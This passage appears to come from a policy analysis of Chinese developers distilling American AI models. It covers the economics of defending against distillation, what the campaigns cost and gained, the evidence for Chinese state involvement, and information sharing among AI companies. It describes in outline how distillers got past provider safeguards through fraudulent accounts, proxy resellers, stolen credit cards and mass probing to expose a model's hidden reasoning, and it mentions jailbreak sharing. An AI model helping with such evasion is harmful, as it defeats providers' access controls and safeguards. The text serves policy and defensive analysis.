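This weakens A's reason to invest. Suppose A loses business in proportion to what the distiller obtains, with the full campaign costing it $100 million a year, and that blocking 90% of the campaign costs $30 million a year. (These figures are also invented.) Without displacement, A would spend $30 million to save $90 million. With B undefended, A would save only $10 million, so it would do better to leave its own model undefended too.

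The four possible combinations leave the distiller with these shares of the original value:

| | B undefended | B blocks 90% |
|---|---|---|
| A undefended | 100% | 100% |
| A blocks 90% | 90% | 10% |

B has no reason to go first either, because its defence changes nothing while A is undefended. But once A has defended itself, B can bring the distiller down from 90% to 10%. If B has as much at stake as A, spending $30 million on defence saves it $80 million. So A might reasonably go first if it expects B to follow, and once both are defended, neither gains by stopping. But if they don't trust each other to invest, both can just as easily stay undefended.

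B may have less to lose, however. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so a stronger Kimi model probably hurts its business less than Anthropic's. Meta would therefore gain less from defending against distillation, even though its decision now affects how much Anthropic's defences achieve.

If A's model is far ahead, though, and B's outputs are only 30% as useful, a distiller that switches to B loses 70% of the value, and A saves $70 million even if B does nothing. The company with the best model therefore has the strongest reason to defend it even if other companies don't defend theirs.

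How much B can replace A also depends on how good the student already is. Suppose A's model scores 90 on some test, B's scores 86 and the student scores 50, and a teacher's value is the gap between its score and the student's. B's model is then worth 36 points and A's 40, which gives the 90% in the example. Once the student reaches 80, B's model is worth 6 points and A's 10, so B can replace only 60% of A's value. If this is roughly right, displacement will become less useful to Chinese developers as they approach the frontier, and the leading American companies will get more from their own defences.

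The calculation also treats the two models as interchangeable, but the September advisory says the Chinese companies want the best capabilities of each. If Moonshot wants something only Claude does well, Gemini can't fully replace Claude. Moonshot's work reportedly slowed even though it had substitutes, which suggests that switching sets a developer back somewhat.

If all providers harden their defences together, the distiller has no better provider to switch to and keeps about 10%. But a campaign can still reach the same target by another route. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that purchases of other people's conversations are much harder to prevent. SenseTime had already obtained some of Claude's answers through such purchases.

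### American models with no gate to defend

Even if every American company hardened its services, distillers could still use open-weight models such as OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b. Defences that restrict or alter a model's answers don't work once a distiller has its own copy, and OpenAI can't recall the copies. Distillers can also get more from an open model than customers of a closed one can usually buy, because they can read its complete reasoning and the probability of every possible next token.

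An open-weight American model limits what closed models' defences can achieve, even when its licence permits distillation. If the best such model is half as useful to a distiller as company A's model, the distiller can switch to it and keep 50% of the value, even when companies A and B both block 90% of distillation.

That limit changes with each model release. Anthropic's safeguards can protect less after a stronger open model comes out, and more after a new closed model does, until open models catch up. Company defences are therefore most useful in the months after a new frontier model is released, when no open model can yet do the same things.

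## What a distillation campaign costs and what it gains

How much a distiller loses when a company blocks it depends on how valuable the model's answers were. IAPS argues that Chinese developers pay very little for answers that are very valuable. The price is fairly easy to check, but well-informed people disagree about the value, which is harder to measure.

### What the answers cost

Most estimates start from one by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo. In his Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he assumed that each exchange in Anthropic's February disclosure contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Moonshot's and MiniMax's 16.4 million exchanges would come to about 150 to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are too few to matter here. At $15 per million tokens, the total would cost between $2.25 million and $6 million.

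That rate of $15 per million tokens is reasonable but probably a little high. According to MINT Research (2026), Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5, so $15 is right if half the tokens were output. Opus 5 came out months after these campaigns, so its price is only a guide. MiniMax mainly wanted coding and tool use, where a model usually rereads a long history at every step and writes comparatively little. If 90% of the tokens were input, the average rate would be $7 and the total would be about $1 million to $2.8 million. If all the tokens were output, the total would be $3.75 million to $10 million.

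The length of an exchange is a bigger uncertainty, because Lambert assumed it rather than measured it. At an average of 2,000 tokens, the cost would be only about $500,000. The September advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI refers to "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" for all six companies, which would fit a much lower average than Lambert's.

Distillers also don't always pay list price. The agencies describe Chinese companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers, which saves money because heavy users pay less per token. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) also mentions stolen credit cards and API keys, so someone else pays. If a transfer station charged half the list price, Lambert's tokens would cost between $1.1 million and $3 million.

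Later campaigns were larger. The same method puts Alibaba's 151 million exchanges at 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, which would cost $23 million to $57 million at $15 per million tokens. That would be a serious expense for a start-up, though not for Alibaba.

### A better comparison than $18 billion

IAPS compares the low cost of distillation with the more than $18 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent on computing for research and development since 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. That sum is 3,000 to 8,000 times the price of Lambert's tokens. Distillers plainly don't save the whole difference, and IAPS doesn't claim that they do.

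The $18 billion paid for more than two years of research at two companies, including ideas that failed. MiniMax got answers about coding and tool use, but it still has to train a base model, employ people who can turn the answers into good training data, and run its own reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.AI) combined. But both Chinese companies still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copied answers haven't replaced their research.

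The agencies make a related mistake about DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million, which they call misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek got by distillation. Epoch AI calculates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil a reasoning model like R1. At a list price of $15 per million, those tokens would cost $60,000, about 1% of the published figure. The agencies have a point only if "true cost" means what the American companies spent to make their models capable of producing that data.

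Distillers mainly avoid the cost of getting similar data elsewhere. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, suggests that Chinese developers copy from models because paying people for the same material costs vastly more and improves quality little. American companies also buy reinforcement-learning environments, simulated settings where a model can attempt tasks and get a score. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, an account of his visits to Chinese developers, Lambert writes that he had heard of Anthropic or OpenAI paying over $10 million for a single environment, and hundreds of millions of dollars a year in total. At $15 per million tokens, everything MiniMax took from Claude would have cost less than half as much as one such environment. A model's answers can't fully substitute for environments, but this comparison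 is a much better guide to the saving than $18 billion.

Distillers also save scarce chips, because American data centres generate the answers. Lambert calls this a shortcut to more computing power and considers it much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

### What the answers teach a model

The most useful public measurements come from DeepSeek's distillation of its own R1 model into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI compares the models' scores on two mathematics tests and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. "Active" parameters are those a model uses for each token.

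| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 almost matched it on MATH but scored nearly a third lower on GPQA. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training computation needed to reach a given score by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH and severalfold on GPQA.

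Such a large difference between two tests made Epoch AI suspicious, so it looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method, so the sixfold saving is an upper bound on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models it distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make a developer's computing power go several times further, which would narrow but not close a tenfold disadvantage.

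A Chinese campaign against Claude might do worse than this, since DeepSeek had R1's complete working and Claude's customers usually don't get Claude's. It might also do better, because the heaviest losses in the table are in students much smaller than their teacher. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

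The distillers have probably collected enough data. Epoch AI gets its 4 billion tokens by multiplying DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples by about 5,000 tokens each. CNAS cites another Epoch AI estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for all of R1's fine-tuning data, which would fit the same number of examples at 8,000 tokens each. CNAS exaggerates when it says that the tokens taken from Claude exceed R1's data "by orders of magnitude" even when divided among the three companies, because an equal share of Lambert's total would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's data. The actual shares were also far from equal. MiniMax took perhaps 20 to 50 times as much as R1's data, but DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to less than 4 billion tokens.

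The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks a set ten times larger would be reasonable, so he accepts that MiniMax's collection could meaningfully improve a model. But raw exchanges aren't finished training data. Developers often generate many tokens to get a few good ones, and training on a particular teacher model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse.

Lambert adds in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Some Chinese research fits this. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes a February 2026 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o, then almost two years old, to write plans for teams of AI agents. If older models are often good enough,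 American companies will gain less from protecting only their newest ones.

### Reinforcement learning and the use of Claude as a grader

Lambert's main reason for expecting distillation to matter less is that developers now get more of a model's final performance from reinforcement learning, where the student learns from its own attempts instead of a teacher's text. The basic method adjusts the student in the direction

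$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

where $x$ is a problem, $y$ is an attempt written by the student, $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the student gives to that attempt, and $r$ is the reward, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. The gradient $\nabla \log p$ is the change that would make the attempt more probable, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the student's own attempts. Claude's answers have no place in this formula. The developer has to generate the attempts with its own model, which Lambert says accounts for most of the computing cost.

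Fine-tuning a student model on copied answers can still help before reinforcement learning starts, a step developers call a cold start. In a hypothetical example, the student solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 tries and gets 16 tries at each problem. It will succeed at least once on only 1.6% of the problems and learn nothing from the others, because every reward is zero. If fine-tuning on Claude's solutions raises its success rate to 5% per try, it will succeed at least once on 56% of the problems.

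CNAS similarly argues that better fine-tuning lets a model learn from harder problems later. Lambert agrees that copied answers are most useful at this early stage, especially when a developer moves into a new field such as research-level physics. So even if most of the final improvement comes from reinforcement learning, a fairly small amount of copied data could determine whether reinforcement learning works at all.

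Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Fox News that reinforcement learning is increasingly critical and that "distillation allows you to extract those capabilities." This is partly true, since Claude's answers reflect the reinforcement learning Anthropic has already done. But a developer that wants its model to surpass those answers still has to do its own reinforcement learning.

Claude can also supply the reward $r$ by grading the student's attempts. CNAS considers a strong grader important for complicated work, but Lambert doubts that it helps much and says Chinese developers couldn't afford to grade with a model like Fable 5.

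Whether Chinese developers could afford to have Claude grade attempts depends on how long the attempts are. CNAS contrasts problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve with problems that take 10 million. At Opus 5's input price, having Claude read a million attempts would cost $50,000 for the short problems and $50 million for the long ones. Grading short tasks is therefore cheap, but Lambert is probably right about long ones, unless the grader reads only the finished product.

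Bans are another difficulty, because a training run that depends on Claude's grades stalls when Anthropic closes the accounts. Lambert thought DeepSeek's access was too scattered for a live training run, and that DeepSeek was more likely running a small experiment or getting an internal model started. If DeepSeek used Claude's grades to train its own grader, it would need only a limited number of them and could keep using the grader after later bans.

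### Is distillation the "critical core"?

The agencies go much further than Lambert, inferring from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. CNAS argues similarly that if distillation weren't benefiting these firms, "it would be a remarkable strategic error."

Distillation campaigns show that Chinese developers find American models' answers useful, but the campaigns are too cheap to show that the developers couldn't manage without those answers. A developer that can run a campaign for $5 million, with little risk of a penalty, should do so whenever it expects to gain more than that, and even a slight improvement to a flagship model could be worth enough.

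A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee on China, agreed with the official and found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

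The timing doesn't clearly support either side. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), measures the gap with an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, so most of the catching up came before those campaigns, and the gap then grew while they were under way. It later shrank again, to 5 points between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, after much larger campaigns. Nobody knows how much distillation went undetected earlier, or how far behind the Chinese companies would have been without it. SCSP itself warns that the narrowing of the gap doesn't prove that distillation caused it.

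Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. Distillation could explain the lag, since a company that learned from American models would tend to stay behind them, but having fewer chips could also explain it.

The White House memorandum NSTM-4, as quoted by Asia Times, says that models built through unauthorized distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original." This is compatible with the advisory, since a company could depend on distillation and still produce an inferior model. But the United States has less to fear from that dependence if the resulting model is much weaker than the original.

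Tests on unfamiliar tasks partly support NSTM-4. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to scaling01. But when Composite (2026) gave models 100 hidden tasks, Fable 5 solved 74% and K3 solved 31%. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 solved 63%, though the agencies accuse Z.AI of distillation too. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, tested models on tax work in *DAYJOB*. The best Claude model passed 10.8% of attempts, while K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max passed none. But a model from the French company Mistral also passed none, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 0.8%, so a poor result on this test isn't a sign of distillation in particular.

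NSTM-4 may also be out of date in some fields. The day after Kratsios issued it, Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, offered the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. The House report describes a more striking case, in which an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so Zhipu can hardly have distilled it at scale. Zhipu could have learned from Fable 5, a related model that went on general sale in June, or from weaker Claude models, but it probably also did a good deal of its own training.

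### The models listed for R1 and V3

The advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and V3. Most of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not yet exist when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

| Model on the agencies' list | Public release | Before R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
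| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024, if this means GPT-4o mini | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | March 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | No |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, if this means GPT-4.1 nano | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

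At most three of the 12 could have contributed to the original versions. DeepSeek could have used the other nine only for later updates. Epoch AI mentions some independent support for this. Comparisons of the words and phrases that different models overuse suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight these comparisons deserve.

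The list also leaves out o1, the reasoning model OpenAI was selling when R1 appeared. According to Lambert, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of obtaining its hidden reasoning traces. The accusation may be true, but the list doesn't support it, because none of the three early models listed was a reasoning model.

In a similar dispute about Kimi K3, the agencies say Moonshot trained it on significant data from Fable 5, while Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any impact. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. That gave Moonshot enough time to add some of Fable 5's answers to the last stage of training, but probably not enough for them to account for most of K3's ability.

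Distillation is probably important to these companies, and the delays reported in November suggest that losing access hurts them. But the public evidence doesn't support calling it a "critical core."

### Why a clean experiment is out of reach

CNAS explains that outside analysts can't run the obvious test of what distillation gains, which is to train the same Chinese model once with the distilled data and once without. They would need the developer's base model, its private training data and the distilled answers, which are scattered across several American companies. A full-size training run also costs hundreds of millions of dollars today, and Epoch AI projects that the cost will pass $1 billion by 2027. The result might then go out of date quickly as distillers change their methods.

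Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and coding tests than on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this if coding skills are easier to extract, but Chinese developers may instead have focused their limited computing power on the skills that customers pay for.

CNAS therefore relies partly on indirect evidence. It quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts." It also points out that China has a relatively undeveloped industry for expert-written data and training environments, and suggests that developers use American models instead. Lambert heard on his visits that the industry was indeed weak, but also that researchers often build environments themselves and that ByteDance and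 Alibaba can call on their own data-labelling teams. (A developer that was distilling Claude would have had little reason to tell an American visitor.)

CNAS recommends smaller controlled experiments, and Anthropic is well placed to run one because it has the exchanges it attributed to MiniMax and can download an open-weight Chinese base model. It could fine-tune one copy of the model on those exchanges and another on ordinary data, then compare them on tests that were in neither training set. The comparison would measure how much Claude's answers add in fine-tuning, but not what distillers gain from using Claude as a grader or from the reinforcement learning that follows fine-tuning.

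## How far the Chinese state stands behind the companies

American officials often describe distillation as something China does, although most of their evidence is about companies. In *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), the House Select Committee on China found that "China extracts frontier capabilities from American AI developers through industrial-scale fraud", but the campaigns it then described were by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory that called distillation the core of six companies' model development. But CyberScoop, reporting on the advisory, called distillation a critical part of "China's AI industrial policy". The distinction between the companies and the state matters because one argument for government action is that private companies can't hold off a state.

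Calling the campaigns "state-linked" could mean that the Chinese state does any of four things:

- Direction: it orders or coordinates the campaigns.
- Awareness: it knows about them and lets them continue.
- Means: it supplies something that makes them easier, such as money, networks or legal cover.
- Use: its army, police or intelligence services use the resulting models.

None of these implies the others. China's army could download a model that Moonshot had published even if nobody in government knew how Moonshot had trained it.

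### Direction

The main public evidence of central direction is that the campaigns resemble each other. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had followed "a similar playbook", and CNAS thought this suggested "sustained, possibly coordinated efforts".

Anthropic's own account suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the companies may have used the same reseller. The playbook consisted of fraudulent accounts and proxy services, which Chinese developers buy from commercial resellers. Three customers of one reseller would look alike to Anthropic even if they had never spoken to each other. The accounts that Alibaba shared with DeepSeek and Xiaomi fit this explanation.

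The campaigns also duplicated each other's work. All three developers Anthropic named in February targeted Claude's agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. A ministry in charge of all three could have had one collect the answers and share them. In September Anthropic described a developer that sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would expose Claude's reasoning. A state programme that shared successful techniques would have made much of that testing unnecessary.

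ByteDance's case also counts against the idea of central direction, because a state programme would probably not leave out one of China's largest AI developers. Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) reports that in 2023 the company's founder forbade researchers to distil rivals' models, and neither Anthropic nor the three agencies named ByteDance among the distillers. The ban may not have been fully effective, though, since CNAS cites an interview in which a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that adversarial distillation was widespread.

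In November Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. According to AsiaOne, which carried the story, the government documents encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models. Beijing's stated aim is to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing. A factory can do that by distilling one of Alibaba's models into a smaller one, without querying Claude.

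Secret orders wouldn't appear in public documents, so their absence there is only weak evidence against state direction. But the public evidence for state direction is weaker still. The House committee calls the conduct "systematic, state-adjacent, and strategically directed" without identifying who directs it.

The state influences what the companies build. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects. But any company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to satisfy the censors, whether or not it distils.

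### Awareness

The joint advisory says the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Under the standards for US intelligence analysis, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%. If the agencies used the word in that sense, they saw a 20% to 45% chance that the government didn't know. They gave no evidence for the judgement, perhaps to protect their sources.

Public evidence shows that Beijing had at least heard the accusations by the summer of 2026. US officials had raised them at the July talks in Chengdu, and China's Ministry of Commerce had publicly answered a question about them. The ministry denies them, but it could easily have asked Moonshot what the company had been doing.

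It's less clear what the government knew in late 2024, when the agencies say the campaigns began. It probably knew about the resellers. CNAS cites a February 2023 *Beijing News* article reporting that the trade in ChatGPT access was booming and might be illegal. The House committee found access openly sold on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, where top listings for Claude showed 50,000 transactions. A government that polices the internet as closely as China's could presumably have shut down much of this trade.

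The Jamestown Foundation describes a study published in 2025 by a team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution. In the team's test, Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. A model can pick up such phrases from web pages, so these answers don't prove that anyone used fake accounts, but they gave officials who followed Chinese AI research reason to be suspicious.

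The Chinese government therefore probably knew about the practice and tolerated it, at least by 2026. That gives Washington a reason to complain to Beijing. But tolerance alone doesn't make distillers more capable, so it doesn't make their campaigns harder for Anthropic to stop.

### Means

The House committee found that the transfer stations it had identified, including CloseAI and BianXie AI, send their traffic over infrastructure run by China Telecom and China Unicom, both state-owned. It calls this infrastructure the "critical backbone" of unauthorized access. Its evidence is the resellers' own websites and hosting companies' online descriptions of their connections to China.

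The finding is probably correct, but it tells us little about whether the state is helping. Let $S$ be the claim that the state deliberately helps the resellers, and $E$ the fact that their traffic uses state-owned carriers. The effect of $E$ on the odds of $S$ is

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(\text{not } S \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid \text{not } S)}$$

Nearly all internet traffic between mainland China and the rest of the world crosses a few state-owned networks, whether or not the sender has any connection to the government. $E$ is therefore almost certain whether or not $S$ is true, so the last fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The carriers also operate in the United States. The House Select Committee on China's *Stranger Pings* (2026) found that they "remained deeply embedded in the U.S. internet ecosystem" after regulators had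 judged them open to exploitation by Beijing.

The committee also concludes that organisations that answer to the Chinese state can access every prompt and output on these networks, and CNAS says much the same. This seems too strong, because websites and APIs normally encrypt their traffic. A carrier can see that a customer has connected to CloseAI and how much data passed, but cannot read the contents. A Chinese intelligence agency that wanted the text would do better to ask the reseller, which can often read the requests and may have saved them.

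Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. A company in mainland China would find it very hard to refuse. But the law doesn't require companies to distil American models, and its existence isn't evidence that an agency has asked any of them for anything. It applies equally to DeepSeek and to ByteDance, which reportedly bans distillation.

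The state does give distillation some general support. Central and local governments have directed subsidies and research funding towards making models small enough to run on drones, satellites and other devices, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. CloseAI, a reseller, lists two public universities, Tsinghua and Peking, among its customers. If that's true, some public money may be reaching the resellers.

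Chinese law does not seem to allow developers to distil foreign models without the owners' consent. Jamestown describes a proposal by a scholar at Xiangtan University that Beijing should let Chinese developers do so for a set fee, even if the owners object. The proposal would have little point if the law already allowed this.

### Use by the army and police

The strongest evidence linking the Chinese state to the accused companies concerns military use of their models. CNAS reports that Unit 61716 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which is responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese firm on a system powered by DeepSeek. Together with the procurement requests that CSET collected, this leaves little doubt that the Chinese military wants and uses models from at least one of the companies. Nobody knows how much of those models' usefulness comes from training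 on the answers of American models.

Some military researchers have also distilled American models themselves. Reuters reported in July on more than 80 papers and patents from institutions linked to the military. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed over 60 of these papers, and Reuters added about two dozen cases. The Reuters review and Cheung's own study for Jamestown therefore rest largely on the same evidence, although Reuters did verify the papers. These are the clearest cases involving American models:

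| Researchers | American model | What they trained |
|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 96941 | GPT-3.5 | A model that summarises source code inside military networks |
| North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry | Claude 3 Haiku | A text classifier for monitoring social media |
| Xidian University, with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police | InstructGPT | A model that learned from InstructGPT's step-by-step reasoning |

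These three cases look like small academic projects that used old or weak American models. OpenAI introduced InstructGPT in January 2022, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest Claude of its generation. The Xidian team generated eight responses to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand, a much smaller effort than Alibaba's millions of exchanges a day. Nothing in the cases suggests that the researchers received data from the companies' campaigns.

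Jamestown points out that Chinese journals publish one to two years after the work is done, so the papers show the minimum that the military can do. The most sensitive work presumably never appears in a journal at all. These gaps are a reason to be uncertain about the military's current work, but they aren't evidence that the work is large.

Unit 96941's researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they had GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a domestic model on the summaries. They would have needed their own model even if OpenAI had accepted them as customers.

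Many of the other papers may have little to do with American models. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model to run on drones, and the Academy of Military Sciences did something similar for recognising targets at sea. Reuters does not name an American model as the teacher in either case. Jamestown says most of the public-security research, such as work on street cameras, appears to distil Chinese models. Neither Reuters nor Jamestown says how many of the papers used an American model.

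Jamestown's study also contains some mistakes. It presents one paper as an attempt to hide that a model has been distilled, but the paper is about planting a backdoor in federated learning, where many participants train one model together. Three other references seem to have been swapped with each other, probably through a clerical error. Jamestown has somewhat better evidence of concealment in a paper on removing watermarks, whose authors it links to the PLA's Cyberspace Force. The study concludes that distilling Western models is important to Chinese AI but "not decisive".

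People who work for the Chinese state can also use American models without distilling them. Anthropic's September report describes a user in China who led a three-person team and had Claude help draft briefings on microwave weapons for senior party, military or security officials. Anthropic banned the account. Even perfect defences against distillation would not have stopped this user, who was using Claude to help write the briefings and not to distil it.

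### Can companies be expected to withstand a state?

One view is that if China's government is behind the distillation campaigns, the American government should take over much of the defence, because companies aren't expected to defend themselves against attacks by a foreign state.

Researchers had already made a similar argument about protecting model weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, identified 38 ways to attack a company that holds valuable weights and set out five levels of security. A company at the highest level could withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that no company could yet reach that level and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

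States have methods that ordinary thieves lack. They can recruit employees, tamper with hardware before delivery and use software flaws that nobody else has found. They can also afford to keep trying, and a single success gives them the whole model. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, and the attempts were independent, a state that tried 50 times would succeed with a probability of

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

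RAND's reasoning only partly applies to distillation. A company that stops 95% of attempts to steal its weights may still lose all of them. But a distiller collects answers one at a time, so a company that blocks 95% of its requests has prevented most of the loss. The 5% that get through may be disproportionately useful, because the first few thousand good answers can teach a model a lot.

Distillers also use fairly ordinary methods. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps full of fake users, whose messages Claude wrote. The studio got around Anthropic's geographic restrictions through Chinese resellers and proxies, much as the distillers did. Since a dating scam operator could do this, the distillers' success is not evidence that they had a state's help.

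Defending against distillation would be much more like protecting model weights if Chinese intelligence recruited someone at OpenAI to explain how its classifiers work, or broke into large customers' systems to send requests from their accounts. Companies couldn't reasonably counter such methods alone. There is no public evidence that either has happened in the distillation campaigns.

### Whether purely commercial copiers are different

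Just Security makes a better argument for government responsibility, which is that the US government has its own security interest in keeping extracted capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, apart from any losses to American companies. This argument relies on the Chinese state's use of the models, for which the evidence is strongest, so it would hold even if Beijing had neither ordered the campaigns nor known about them.

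But the same argument can apply to a copier with no connection to China. Suppose a French start-up distilled Claude through fake accounts and published the weights. China's army could download them as easily as it can download Kimi. Anthropic says its research shows that a distilled model can help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. It also says the research shows that Claude's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but if it's right, the American public would have reason to fear the start-up's model no matter who downloaded it.

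US companies have also reported copying from outside China. The House committee quotes OpenAI as saying that adversarial distillation on its platform comes mostly from China "and occasionally from Russia". Google reported that attacks on Gemini were not limited to China.

Conversely, a Chinese developer may take skills that matter little to national security. The joint advisory lists customer-service dialogue among the skills Alibaba took, and creative writing among DeepSeek's. If the campaigns had collected nothing else, the harm would have been mainly commercial, and the government would owe OpenAI and Anthropic roughly what it owes any business whose customers defraud it, including police who investigate stolen credit cards and courts that hear its claims. It would owe them the same if the French start-up had taken those skills.

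The amount of extra help should depend mainly on how dangerous the copied abilities are and who is likely to get them. Officials still have a reason to stress Chinese developers' links to the state, because some sanctions require a connection to a foreign government or a security threat.

What an American company can do about copying depends partly on where the copier is based. If a French start-up copied its models, Anthropic could sue in France, and American police could ask French police for help. Against Moonshot, Anthropic has no comparable remedy unless the Chinese authorities choose to cooperate. An American company may therefore need its own government's help even against a purely commercial copier in China.

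## Sharing warnings between competitors and with government

American companies could get some of the help they need from each other. By comparing what they have seen, they may notice a campaign spread too thinly for any one of them to detect, and if several companies block it together, the people running it have fewer models left to distill. The companies' existing organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, could arrange this, but through the summer of 2026 they made little use of it against distillation.

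### What the Frontier Model Forum does

The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes:

- weaknesses in their models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards)
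- threats, such as who is attacking and how
- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons

The list doesn't mention distillation, though distillation presumably counts as a threat. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. If OpenAI warned Google about a suspicious customer, Google could check that customer's accounts but couldn't use the warning to win the customer's business.

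The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 mentions shared collections of jailbreaks but does not mention distillation. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" from the first year but gives no figures. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that by April the three companies had begun using the Forum to detect distillation. This seems to have achieved little at first. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in August, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, later told Congress that antitrust worries had made members wary of even discussing ways to detect distillation, and that they had not yet discussed how to counter it. OpenAI has since given the Forum details of the operation it stopped in July.

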